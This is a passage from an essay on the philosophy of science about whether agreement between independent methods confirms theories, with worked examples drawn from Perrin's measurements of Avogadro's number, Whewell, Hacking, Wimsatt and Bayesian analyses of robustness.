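Van Fraassen is less convincing about Perrin's aims. He says that Perrin was convinced from the start that no further evidence for particles was needed. But Chen and Hricko, following the philosopher Stathis Psillos, report that in 1901 Perrin still called the choice between continuous and discontinuous matter a question of "taste", and that by 1911 he thought experiments had demonstrated the reality of molecules. He had changed his mind about the question that van Fraassen sets aside. Van Fraassen also concedes that the measurements could have disagreed, however tightly physicists had built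 the theory, so it is natural to ask why they agreed. One may decline to answer because of a general view about the aims of science, but nothing in Perrin's work would justify declining.

### One reliable method

Hudson denies that Perrin's case rested on agreement between independent methods. In his account, Perrin trusted one method, which used the height distribution of the grains, and calibrated the others against it. When another method gave the same value, this showed that the assumptions behind that method were sound.

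This describes part of Perrin's work well, above all his test of Einstein's displacement formula against the N he already had. But the trusted method gave too high a value, and if Perrin had used it to correct Rutherford's best radioactive values, he would have made them worse. Calibration also does little to explain why results from radium and furnaces impressed people. Rutherford and Geiger's count of flashes on a screen added evidence because it did not depend on Perrin's work.

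### Psillos and Chalmers on what the theory earned

Psillos sets out the case for molecules as an argument about probabilities. Let p be the probability of the atomic hypothesis before the agreement, and let f be the probability of the agreement if the hypothesis is false, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is true. Then the probability afterwards is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If p is 0.2 and f is 0.001, the result is more than 0.99. Psillos argues that p was not very low, because Perrin and others had ruled out rival explanations of Brownian movement, and that f was tiny, because nobody would expect these values to agree if there were no molecules. The result depends heavily on f. If p were still 0.2 but f were 0.5, the result would be only one third. f is hard to know, because the alternatives to atoms include some that nobody has proposed.

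Chen and Hricko also see a difficulty in saying what the "atomic hypothesis" is. Psillos says that its key assumption is that matter is discontinuous. Chen and Hricko doubt that such a thin claim explains enough to deserve a reasonable starting probability, since philosophers had believed it for centuries without much success. A richer hypothesis explains more, but they think Perrin's experiments did not confirm its additional claims.

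Alan Chalmers, a philosopher and historian of science, deals with this by asking which parts of the theory the evidence tested. He accepts that the kinetic theory was strictly false, but thinks that such varied evidence would have been very unlikely to fit its predictions unless most of its claims were roughly correct. In his book on the history of atomism, the chapter *Atomism Vindicated?* concludes that after Perrin's experiments and the discovery of the electron there was little room to doubt that particles exist far below the limits of observation. It denies that this vindicated the philosophers who had sought the ultimate constituents of matter, because modern atoms have parts. The book's opening chapter, *Atomism*, credits Perrin with establishing that gases consist of "a specifiable number of molecules in random motion".

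Chalmers's approach is a better answer to van Fraassen than a defence of the whole kinetic theory. Van Fraassen notes that Perrin modelled molecules as both perfectly hard and perfectly elastic, which is a contradiction, because a body has to deform to rebound elastically. A contradictory model can't be true, so no measurement could have proved it. But the helium count doesn't depend on how molecules rebound, so it can support the claim that particles exist without supporting that model.

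### Could Perrin have excluded every alternative?

Even when a theory is divided into separate claims, the catch-all hypothesis remains a problem, because Perrin may have eliminated every rival he could name, but the truth might have been something else. Roush (2005), in *Tracking Truth*, argues for judging scientific claims piece by piece, according to the evidence for each. She thinks scientists solved the catch-all problem for atoms. She reduces the atomic hypothesis to a modest claim, roughly that there are separate, submicroscopic things that move independently, and looks for a test that distinguishes it from every alternative. Scientists would not need to list the alternatives if they could show that all of them predict a different result. Mayo's argument about neighbouring grains similarly rules out all external disturbances, known and unknown, because each should make nearby grains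 move together.

Stanford (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, replies that this strategy fails even for atoms and will rarely if ever work for fundamental theories. A claim and its denial logically cover every possibility, but it is hard to know what the denial predicts. Scientists work that out from the alternatives they can imagine, and Stanford cites historical evidence that they have repeatedly failed to imagine serious ones.

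Later physics illustrates the problem. In 1957 Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz published equations for a continuous fluid with small random stresses in it. The equations contain no molecules, yet physicists have derived Brownian movement from them. This shows that the random movement of grains does not by itself imply that the liquid is made of particles, although the equations are not a serious rival to molecules, because physicists regard them as an approximation and attribute the stresses to molecular motion. A test that divided "independent particles" from "disturbances that push neighbours together" would have left out the possibility of a continuous fluid with random stresses.

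The wider agreement helps where the test on grains falls short. In the continuous fluid, a constant equal to R/N fixes the strength of the random stresses. The equations don't explain why this N should match the number of helium atoms that Rutherford and Geiger obtained by counting flashes. A rival theory would have to explain this match as well as the movement of the grains. Stanford can still say that some unconceived theory might do so, and logic doesn't rule it out. But the agreement makes such a theory harder to construct, because it would have to connect fields that only the molecular hypothesis had connected.

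In a 2016 paper on unconceived alternatives, Matthias Egg defends a realism limited to things of which scientists have causal knowledge. He argues that Stanford's examples do not threaten this position, and applies it to Perrin. On this view, physicists could know that molecular impacts move the grains while being wrong about much of the theory of molecules. The view has the same weakness that Mayo found in Cartwright's. If "molecule" means whatever moves the grains, the knowledge is safe but has very little content. To say that the cause consists of many separate bodies, one needs some theory about how such bodies would move a grain. Mayo concludes that one can infer the cause only by accepting some laws about how it works. Egg's answer therefore protects a limited claim about molecules if those laws are secure, and they need their own evidence.

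### What the agreement supported

Chen and Hricko credit Perrin with a very modest discovery. They hold that he showed atoms and molecules to be real only in the sense of being unobservable, discrete particles, because he determined how many there are in a fixed amount of a substance, and anything that can be counted must come in separate units. They find this reasoning in Perrin's 1926 Nobel lecture. He said that the laws of chemistry give only ratios, so they would be unchanged if atoms were a thousand times smaller, or even infinitely small, in which case matter would be continuous. A definite value for N rules out continuous matter.

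Counting things does not always show that they exist, since one can count the characters in a novel. Chen and Hricko answer that their criterion applies only to experiments, and that nobody ever determined the number of caloric particles, the supposed particles of heat, in a given volume. That is true, but their criterion depends more on agreement between methods than they acknowledge. Putting measurements into one of Perrin's formulas gives a value of N even if the fluid is continuous and has no molecules to count. The value looks like a count because other formulas, and a literal count of alpha particles, give nearly the same number.

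Chen and Hricko also deny that Perrin's results confirmed Einstein's theory of Brownian movement, because Perrin used the theory as an instrument and because it ignores the details of a grain's path. This seems too strict, since the formula gave nearly the same N for grains of very different mass, which is good evidence that it describes how grains move. An idealized formula can be right about how far a grain travels without describing every turn it takes.

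Van Fraassen would object that their minimal claim is too weak to test. He says the bare hypothesis of atomic structure has not been tested by itself, since only richer theories are informative enough. But the richer theories behind the thirteen values did not all agree. The grain experiments assume that energy is shared equally among all kinds of motion, while Planck's formula for the furnace spectrum works only because the radiation breaks that rule. Both led to a similar N. Their agreement can't support equal sharing as a universal law, but it can support the claim that both theories share, that there is a definite number of particles per mole.

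In a 2021 essay, Teru Miyake and George Smith turn to molecular spectroscopy for better evidence about what molecules are like. Spectroscopists measure the light that molecules absorb and emit, and use quantum theory to infer their structure. In hydrogen chloride, the spacing of certain infrared lines implies that the two nuclei are about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart. Replacing the hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, should reduce the spacing by nearly half while hardly changing the distance, and it does. The thirteen values of N could not provide such a check, because counting molecules does not reveal how their atoms are arranged.

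| Claim | Did the agreement support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Matter consists of discrete particles | Yes | Methods based on different and partly conflicting theories gave a similar finite number |
| A mole contains about 6 or 7 × 10²³ of them | Yes, roughly | The values ran from 60 to 75 × 10²², and Perrin's preferred 68.5 was 14 per cent too high |
| Grains and molecules have the same average energy | Only roughly | The grain experiments gave a higher N than most of the radioactive methods |
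| Molecules are hard elastic spheres | No | Only some methods assumed it, and the viscosity calculation gave 40 for oxygen but 62 for argon |
| Molecules obey classical mechanics | No | The heat capacities of gases contradicted it, and Planck's value came from a formula that departs from it |
| All atoms of an element are identical and indivisible | No | None of the methods tested it, and it is false |

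## Why did Whewell, Hacking and Wimsatt trust agreement?

The measurements of Avogadro's number supported some claims about molecules much better than others. Anyone who trusts agreement therefore has to say what kind of claim it supports, and Whewell, Wimsatt and the philosopher Ian Hacking had different kinds in mind. Whewell thought that a theory must be true if it explains facts of a kind it was not made for. Hacking argued that agreement between two unrelated instruments can show that a structure exists even if nobody has a theory of it. Wimsatt described a general procedure for finding whatever stays the same, whether an object, a number or a theorem, when scientists change their methods.

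### Whewell's tests of a hypothesis

Whewell held that a scientist who discovers a law has to add an idea that ties the facts together. Tycho Brahe had recorded the positions of Mars, but Johannes Kepler had to add the idea of an ellipse to connect them into an orbit. Because the idea comes from the mind, scientists need a way to check that it is the right one. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, finds four such tests in Whewell's work, each stricter than the last.

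In *Novum Organon Renovatum*, Whewell (1858) held that a hypothesis must fit the facts it was made to explain and should also predict new facts of the same kind. He did not regard this success as proof, since ancient astronomers predicted eclipses correctly while believing that the planets moved on circles upon circles. Consilience is a harder test, because the hypothesis has to explain facts of a different kind without adjustment. A true theory should also become simpler and more unified as scientists extend it to new subjects. Whewell thought this was hardly a separate test from consilience, because a theory that already explains the new facts needs no additions.

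Whewell's main example was Newton's theory of gravitation. Kepler's third law states that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. In a circular orbit, the planet's acceleration towards the Sun is 4π²r/T². If T² is proportional to r³, this acceleration is proportional to 1/r², so the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance. Kepler's other two laws state that each planet moves in an ellipse and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Nobody had seen how these were connected with the third law, but Newton showed that they also follow from an inverse-square attraction towards the Sun.

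The attraction that pulls an apple to the ground should also hold the Moon in its orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so it should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3600 of the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared, or 0.0027. The Moon's distance of 384,000 kilometres and its period of 27.3 days give the same figure. According to Whewell, Newton's first calculation gave a fall of 13 feet where the theory required 16, and Newton put the idea aside. Whewell admired him for this, because a man "in love with his own fancies" would have found an excuse.

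Whewell was most impressed that Newton's theory of gravity explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that takes about 26,000 years. Precession had no obvious connection with the small disturbances in the orbits of the Moon and planets, which were evidence that all bodies attract one another. But if all bodies attract one another, the Sun and Moon must pull on the bulge around the Earth's equator and slowly turn the Earth's axis, so no new force was needed to explain precession.

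Whewell contrasted the wave theory of light with the particle theory, whose supporters had to give the particles "fits" to explain the colours of thin films, such as soap bubbles, and "sides" to explain polarization. The wave theory did better, and its success shows that consilience can include agreement on a number. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes around shadows, and the result agreed closely with the value he had already obtained from thin films.

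"Without adjustment" still allows some changes to a theory. Whewell admitted that wave theorists had to suppose that light vibrates at right angles to its path to explain polarization. He excused this because the same supposition then explained double refraction, in which a crystal splits one ray into two. Menachem Fisch argues in *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (1985) that a theory gains exceptionally strong support when scientists stretch its concepts to cover new laws. He also argues that later writers usually mean something quite different by "consilience".

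### Whewell's guarantee and Mill's reply

Whewell wrote that, as far as he knew, "no example can be pointed out, in the whole history of science" of consilience supporting a hypothesis that later proved false. Laudan (1981), in *William Whewell on the consilience of inductions*, treats consilience as one of the empiricist parts of Whewell's philosophy, which other scholars had neglected while focusing on his belief in innate ideas. Whewell's appeal to history is empirical, but a perfect record up to 1858 could not rule out a later exception, and physicists have since replaced or revised both of Whewell's favourite theories.

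Coko suspects that Whewell's certainty had a religious source. Whewell believed that God had made the world according to certain ideas and had put the beginnings of the same ideas in human minds. He wrote that "our Ideas are given us by the same power which made the world". If so, people would have a limited number of ideas to try, and God would hardly have made a world in which a wrong one fitted two unrelated sets of facts. Whewell did not present this as a step in his argument for consilience, but Coko offers it as the best explanation of his confidence. Without such a guarantee, a different hypothesis might explain the same facts equally well.

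Whewell compared a scientist who predicts new facts to someone who works out the key to a coded message from the visible part and then reads the hidden part correctly. For consilience, he imagined two people who decipher different messages and arrive at the same key. John Stuart Mill replied that a wrong reading that fits all the visible letters might also fit the hidden ones, for example if the author had deliberately given the message a double meaning. He thought facts counted equally as evidence whether or not anyone had expected them. He also rejected the idea that a coincidence is impossible because people can't conceive of it, since what they can conceive depends on their habits and past experience.

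Mill thought a hypothesis was proved only when nothing else could lead to the same facts. He thought Newton had met this standard for the direction of the force on the planets, because a planet sweeps out equal areas around the Sun only if the force points towards the Sun. He did not think wave theorists had met it for the ether, the medium they supposed light waves travel through. Their only evidence was that the ether helped to explain the behaviour of light, and physicists later abandoned the idea.

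Mill was wrong to give unexpected success no extra weight. An astronomer who can add a circle for every irregularity can fit almost any observations, so a good fit is weak evidence for his theory. Newton had much less freedom to adjust his theory when he applied it to precession. But Mill was right that success doesn't eliminate rivals. An attraction that weakened with distance to the power of 2.000000001 instead of 2 would also have fitted every observation Whewell knew. That rival is harmless, because it keeps nearly everything in Newton's theory. A more serious rival would have the same observable consequences but a different account of what exists, and consilience alone can't rule it out.

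### What Hacking saw in the microscope

Hacking made a more limited claim, which avoids much of Mill's objection. He wanted to show that scientists can know that some things too small to see are real, whatever happens to the theories about them. Van Fraassen disagreed. He thinks scientists who accept a theory need believe only what it says about things people can observe. Hacking's *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, explains what van Fraassen counts as observable. The moons of Jupiter qualify because someone could travel there and look at them, but a blood platelet, a cell fragment that helps blood clot, does not, because nobody can see one with the naked eye.

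Hacking answers that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. People used microscopes for two centuries before anyone understood how they form an image. In 1873 Ernst Abbe explained that the image depends on diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine details. Hacking says people learn to see with a microscope by doing things to the specimen. A biologist can push a fine glass needle through the wall of a cell, turn a screw to inject fluid, and watch the fluid come out where she meant to put it. This doesn't prevent every mistake. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were debating whether certain globules were part of living tissue, and the globules turned out to be artefacts of the instrument.

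Agreement between microscopes gives a further check. Under an electron microscope, platelets show small dark spots, which biologists call dense bodies. The microscopist Richard Skaer, who taught Hacking about the subject, expected to prove that they were artefacts. He compared electron micrographs with pictures from a fluorescence microscope. The spots appeared in the same places in both, and according to Hacking, Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong.

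The comparison was persuasive because the two instruments use different physics. An electron microscope sends electrons through the specimen and focuses them with magnetic lenses, and the parts that scatter electrons most strongly look dark. In a fluorescence microscope, substances in the specimen absorb light of one colour and give off light of another, which glass lenses focus. A fault in a magnetic lens has no effect on how a substance glows. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if such different processes repeatedly produced the same pattern when it was not in the cell.

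Such a detailed match is very unlikely to be due to luck. Suppose we divide the picture of a platelet into 100 small squares and find spots in five of them. There are about 75 million ways to choose five squares from 100, so two pictures with randomly placed spots would almost never match.

Skaer didn't need to know what the dense bodies were made of or what they did. The pictures supported a claim about where the bodies were. Biochemists could investigate their nature later, and could change their minds about what the bodies did without doubting that they existed. The dense bodies also fit Salmon's idea of a common cause, since the same objects affected both the electrons and the light.

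However, both microscopes show the specimen as it is after preparation. If drying the platelets had made some of their contents clump, the clumps would have appeared in the same places in both pictures. Agreement between microscopes is therefore good evidence against faults in either instrument, but biologists also have to vary the preparation to rule out faults in the specimen.

Van Fraassen could accept that the pictures matched and still refuse to believe that they showed what a platelet is like. Hacking responded with an example of an object whose shape people already know. Microscopists use tiny metal grids with a letter in each square to find their place on a specimen. To make one, a draughtsman draws a large grid in ink, and a manufacturer shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal in the same pattern. The result is too small to read with the naked eye, but microscopes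 that work by quite different processes all show the squares and letters of the original drawing. Hacking thought nobody could seriously doubt that the tiny object was a lettered grid, since people had made it to be one.

In 1985, van Fraassen objected that this assumes what Hacking needs to prove. The manufacturer tried to make a tiny lettered grid, but we can know that he succeeded only if we already trust the process or the microscope. The objection is logically sound but leads to an odd position. The manufacturer could stop the reduction at any size, and anyone could check the larger grids by eye. Someone who accepts the larger grids but doubts the smallest must explain why photographic reduction should become unreliable just where human eyesight fails.

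The grid gives less support to the claim that the dense bodies are real. Its bars are roughly a hundred times wider than a dense body, so a microscope could show the grid correctly and still produce false details at the smaller scale. Hacking has to rely on the agreement between the two microscopes instead.

### Wimsatt's procedure

Wimsatt thought that scientists use the same kind of reasoning with instruments, psychological tests and mathematical models. He set it out in a 1981 paper that Soler and colleagues reprint. What he called robustness analysis has four steps:

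1. Examine several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same in their results.
3. Work out how far it stays the same, and on what conditions this depends.
4. Explain any cases in which it does not.

A straight stick half in water, for example, looks bent but feels straight, although sight and touch agree on its thickness. Out of the water it looks straight too, so the disagreement depends on the water. Light changes direction when it passes from water into air. The thickness is robust, unlike the bend, and the observer has learned something about the limits of eyesight. Wimsatt valued disagreements because, when two instruments give different results for what must be the same object, the difference can reveal a bias in one of them.

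The procedure can also miss things that are real. Wimsatt takes an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Technicians combined several weak satellite images of Mars so that features in a fixed position added up and random specks averaged out. Mars's moon Deimos was in a different place in each image, so the process removed it along with the specks. The scientists knew that Deimos was there and could adjust the program to recover it, but otherwise they could have mistaken it for noise.

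Wimsatt supported his procedure with an argument from engineering. If a conclusion depends on m steps in a row, each with a chance p of error, the chance that every step is right is (1 − p)ᵐ. A hundred steps with a 1 per cent chance of error each will all succeed only 37 per cent of the time. But if there are m independent ways to reach the conclusion, each with a chance p of error, the chance that they all fail is only pᵐ. Three methods that each fail 20 per cent of the time will all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. However, the formula gives only the chance that every method fails, and does not show which method is right when they disagree. It also holds only if the methods fail independently.

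Wimsatt applied this argument to whole theories. The physicist Richard Feynman had pointed out that physicists can derive many fundamental laws from several different starting points. Wimsatt inferred that laws with more independent derivations should be more likely to survive a scientific revolution, because scientists could give up one assumption and still reach the law from others. This is plausible when only part of a theory fails, but multiple derivations offer less protection if they all depend on an assumption that nobody has thought to question.

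### Campbell and Fiske's test of traits

Wimsatt also drew on a 1959 paper in which Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check psychological tests. A questionnaire about sociability might instead measure how much people want to make a good impression. To find out, a psychologist measures at least two traits by at least two methods and calculates the correlation between each pair of results. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. In the invented figures below, employees describe themselves in a questionnaire and their colleagues also rate them.

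| | Questionnaire: sociability | Questionnaire: diligence | Colleagues: sociability | Colleagues: diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: sociability | (0.90) | | | |
| Questionnaire: diligence | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| Colleagues: sociability | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Colleagues: diligence | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.86) |

The figures in brackets give the reliability of each measure, for example how closely its results match when the psychologist repeats it. The correlations of 0.60 and 0.55 are between different measures of the same trait, and Campbell and Fiske called this agreement convergent validity. They also required discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits should agree less strongly. The example meets this requirement because 0.60 and 0.55 are higher than the correlations between different traits, whether the method is the same (0.30 and 0.35) or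 different (0.15 and 0.12).

Suppose sociability and diligence correlated at 0.75 within each method. The scores would depend more on the method than on the trait, perhaps because some employees praise themselves in every answer and colleagues give people they like high marks for everything. Or suppose every correlation between the questionnaire and the colleagues' ratings was about 0.6, including those between different traits. The two methods would still agree about sociability, but they might both be measuring a single general impression. A psychologist who looked only for agreement would miss this. Wimsatt reports that Campbell and Fiske found very few of the properties proposed in the social sciences did well on both requirements.

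### Degrees of robustness

Wimsatt's criterion allows one thing to be more robust than another, since there may be more ways to detect it. Eronen compares the temperature of an object, which scientists can measure in many ways, with the Higgs boson, which they could detect in very few when he wrote. He avoids the strange conclusion that the boson is less real than the temperature by treating robustness as a measure of how well scientists can justify a belief. They had less reason to believe in the boson, but its existence is not a matter of degree.

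Several methods can also agree because they share an assumption or a bias, which Wimsatt calls pseudo-robustness. He mentions a criticism of intelligence tests on these grounds, and ends his paper with a set of biological models that agreed because they contained the same mistakes. He warns that good investigators can miss such failures for a long time.

Wimsatt also cited a 1971 study by Martha McClintock of the menstrual cycles of 135 women in college dormitories, as a case where one could identify the same groups by biology or by friendship. In his account, the cycles had synchronized within 17 groups, each made up of the women who spent most time together. Many later studies failed to find such synchrony, and critics argued that errors in the original analysis could have produced it. The groups of friends may still be real, but the biological evidence for them is much weaker than Wimsatt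 supposed.

### Do agreeing models provide evidence?

Wimsatt took the word "robust" from Levins, who advised comparing several simplified models of a population. Levins wrote of the results that such models share, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." With only one model, it is often hard to tell which simplifications affect the result. Levins gave the example of a map, where everyone knows that distances correspond to distances on the ground and that the colours are arbitrary. The user of an ecological model may not know which of its features are like the colours.

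A standard model of predators and their prey shows how this works. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, a the rate at which each predator catches them, b the number of new predators for each prey eaten, and m the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are on average 500 prey and 100 predators. Suppose the prey are pests, and a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both species at a rate of 0.1. This lowers r to 0.9 and raises m to 0.6, so the average number of pests rises to 600 and the average number of predators falls to 90.

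The model falsely assumes that prey would multiply for ever without predators. Replacing rV with rV(1 − V/K), where K is the largest number of prey that the land can support, corrects this. If K is 2,000, the populations settle at 500 prey and 75 predators without spraying, and at 600 prey and 60 predators with it. The predator numbers differ from those in the original model, but spraying still increases the prey and reduces the predators. Ecologists call this result the Volterra principle, after the mathematician Vito Volterra.

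In 1993, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that agreement of this kind is not evidence. If scientists knew that one of their models was true, anything implied by all of them would have to be true. But Levins described his models as lies, and if every model is false, it is unclear why a result they all imply should be true. The models might agree because they share a feature that the world lacks. Scientists can also produce this agreement without observing anything, so it would be strange if it could confirm a claim about nature.

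The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied in 2006 that modellers also look for the structure that produces their common result. In the predator models, the structure is that more prey lead to more predators, and more predators lead to fewer prey. The modellers can then claim that a pesticide which harms both populations will favour the prey if the populations are linked in this way and nothing else interferes. They can prove mathematically that this result follows in the models. The evidence that it applies to real animals comes from ecologists' earlier finding that equations of this kind can represent how populations grow, which Weisberg called low-level confirmation.

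Weisberg's reply gives agreement among models a useful role but concedes Orzack and Sober's main point. The second predator model adds no observations of animals. It shows that the result does not depend on unlimited growth, which helps ecologists decide what to check in the field. Both models assume that food limits the predators, and their agreement can't show whether it does. If a shortage of nesting sites limits them instead, spraying may kill prey without changing the number of predators. Eronen points out that Orzack and Sober's objection does not apply to detection by several methods, because each method typically brings its own observations.

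## How much should agreement raise our confidence?

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives a way to calculate how much agreement between determinations should raise confidence in a claim:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it rained overnight, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a wet pavement, which is certain after rain and has a 10 per cent chance otherwise, because street cleaners sometimes come by. The likelihood ratio is 10, and multiplying the odds by it gives 10 to 4, or a 71 per cent chance of rain. Psillos's formula for the atomic hypothesis is the same rule, where f is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio.

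### Agreement by accident

Suppose physicists know only that a quantity lies within four orders of magnitude, say between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. One method gives a value, and we draw a window 0.2 orders of magnitude wide around it, from about 21 per cent below the value to 26 per cent above. A worthless second method, whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, has a probability of 0.2/4, or 0.05, of landing in the window. Four such methods, if independent, would all land there with a probability of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If the methods work, the probability that all four land there might be one half, which would make the likelihood ratio 80,000. Perrin's values of N, from 60 to 75 × 10²², would fit into a window half as wide.

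The result depends on how much people knew beforehand. If earlier estimates had already narrowed the range to one order of magnitude, four worthless methods would all land in the window about once in 625 tries. The calculation also assumes that the methods' errors are independent. It would therefore give an enormous likelihood ratio to the agreement of ten witnesses who were all misled by the same trick number plate.

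### A fault that the methods share

Suppose three methods test a claim. Each has a 90 per cent chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false, so one positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the methods are independent, the ratios multiply, and three positive results have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Someone who began by giving the claim a 20 per cent chance should now give it more than 99 per cent.

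Now add a 5 per cent chance of a common fault that makes every result positive whatever the truth. Perhaps all three laboratories took their samples from the same contaminated bottle. The probability of three positive results is then

if the claim is true: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9³ = 0.743

if the claim is false: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.051

The likelihood ratio falls from 729 to about 14.6, and the person who began at 20 per cent confidence should end at 78 per cent. If the claim is false and all three results are positive, the fault caused the agreement 98 per cent of the time.

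Adding more methods with the same weakness cannot solve the problem. The probability of unanimous positive results is at most 1 if the claim is true and at least 0.05 if it is false, so the ratio of the two is at most 20. In this example, it stays well below that limit.

| Number of methods, all positive | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
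| 1 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 729 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 13.4 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 7.6 |

The ratio falls after the third method because even good methods sometimes miss a true claim. Ten working methods would all give positive results only about 35 per cent of the time, so ten positive results out of ten start to suggest that the fault produced them.

Two other steps help much more. The laboratories can check the bottle, and if that reduces the chance of contamination from 5 per cent to 1, the ratio for three methods rises to about 67. Or they can add a fourth method that uses its own sample and so can't share the fault. A positive result from that method multiplies the ratio by 9, to 131, while a positive result from a fourth method that used the same bottle would lower it slightly.

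### The alternatives that nobody has listed

So far "false" has meant a single possibility with known consequences. Suppose instead that a scientist gives a probability of 0.3 to her claim, 0.5 to a known rival, and 0.2 to the catch-all hypothesis that some unlisted alternative is true. She uses three methods like those above that share no fault. Each has a 0.9 chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 0.1 chance if the known rival is true. All three results are positive.

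To update, she multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the results if that hypothesis is true. This gives 0.3 × 0.729 = 0.2187 for the claim and 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for the known rival. She then has to do the same for the catch-all and divide the claim's figure by the total of all three, but she doesn't know how probable the results are under the catch-all, and the answer depends on it.

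| Probability of three positive results if the catch-all is true | Final probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.001, the same as for the known rival | 0.997 |
| 0.125, as if each result were a coin toss | 0.90 |
| 0.729, the same as for the claim | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.52 |

If the unlisted alternatives predict the results as well as the claim does, more agreement of the same kind can't favor the claim over them. Each new positive result multiplies the probabilities of the claim and the unlisted alternatives by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2 and such results can never raise the claim's probability above 0.6.

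Nobody can state the missing number, which is the probability that the catch-all gives to the results. The catch-all is a collection of theories, so this probability is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is. To calculate it, the scientist would need to know what the theories are, what each predicts, and how plausible each is. She knows none of this for unconceived alternatives. If she thinks of another rival, she can calculate its predictions, but it then joins the known rivals and she still knows nothing about the rest.

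The history of physics gives the scientist reason not to set the average low by assuming that unknown theories would mostly predict something else. In 1850, the unlisted alternatives to Newton's theory of gravitation included general relativity, which gives almost the same planetary positions. A physicist who assumed that any unknown theory would fit the planets badly would have been wrong about the theory that later replaced Newton's. The scientist's starting figure of 0.2 for the catch-all is also a guess, because she doesn't know which theories it contains.

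The odds of the claim against its known rival have risen from 3:5 to 437:1, whatever the catch-all predicts. Agreement can therefore decide between two stated theories and still leave the probability of the favoured one uncertain.

### What independence requires

Likelihood ratios may be multiplied only if the results are conditionally independent. For two results A and B, this means that

P(A and B | claim true) = P(A | claim true) × P(B | claim true)

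P(A and B | claim false) = P(A | claim false) × P(B | claim false)

In other words, someone who already knew whether the claim was true could learn nothing about one result from the other. Stegenga and Menon prove that if two results each support a claim and meet these two conditions, together they support it more strongly than either does alone.

They also show that theoretical independence does not guarantee this. In their example, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of whom come from La Jolla in California. She finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both from the murderer. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40 per cent. Each clue alone raises the chance that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent, and multiplying the likelihood ratios would raise it to 69 per cent.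 But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together reduce the chance to one third.

The tests for hair and blood have nothing important in common, so a fault in one would not affect the other. The reversal comes from how the two features are distributed among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and do not suggest that such reversals are common in science. They argue that scientists can't detect one by inspecting their instruments, because it depends on how the results are related under the particular hypothesis they are testing.

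The condition for a false claim is especially hard to meet, because a claim can be false in several ways. In the example with the catch-all, suppose that the unlisted alternatives make positive results as likely as the claim does. If the claim is false, the chance that the first method gives a positive result is about 33 per cent. But a positive result makes it more likely that one of the unlisted alternatives is true, which raises the chance of a second positive result to about 73 per cent. So the results are dependent even if the instruments are entirely separate. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the three results as if they were independent would give about 20, but the correct combined ratio is 3.5.

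Even if both conditions hold, they guarantee only some increase in support. Stegenga and Menon think many philosophers expect more from agreement between independent methods, treating it as a reason to believe that the thing measured is real. But showing that a claim has become more probable doesn't show that it is probable enough to believe.

### Can repeating a test be better than varying it?

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the idea, named by philosophers, that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or useless, and the scientist doesn't know which. A useless instrument gives positive results at random, at a fixed rate.

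Suppose an instrument has only a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and a useless one gives positive results 20 per cent of the time. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. Positive results from two separate such instruments have a ratio of 2.25², or about 5.1. But two positive results from the same instrument have a ratio of 0.232/0.032, or about 7.3. A useless instrument would give two positive results only 4 per cent of the time, so the second result is good evidence that the instrument works, which also makes the first more credible.

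If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the rate at which a useless one gives positive results, two positive results are stronger evidence from separate instruments than from the same one whenever 2(1 − r)(1 − a) is less than 1. Repeating the test on the same instrument can therefore be better only if the instrument is more likely to be useless than reliable, and if a useless one would give mostly negative results. With a more trustworthy instrument, for which r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, two positive results have a likelihood ratio of 81 from separate instruments and 17 from the same one.

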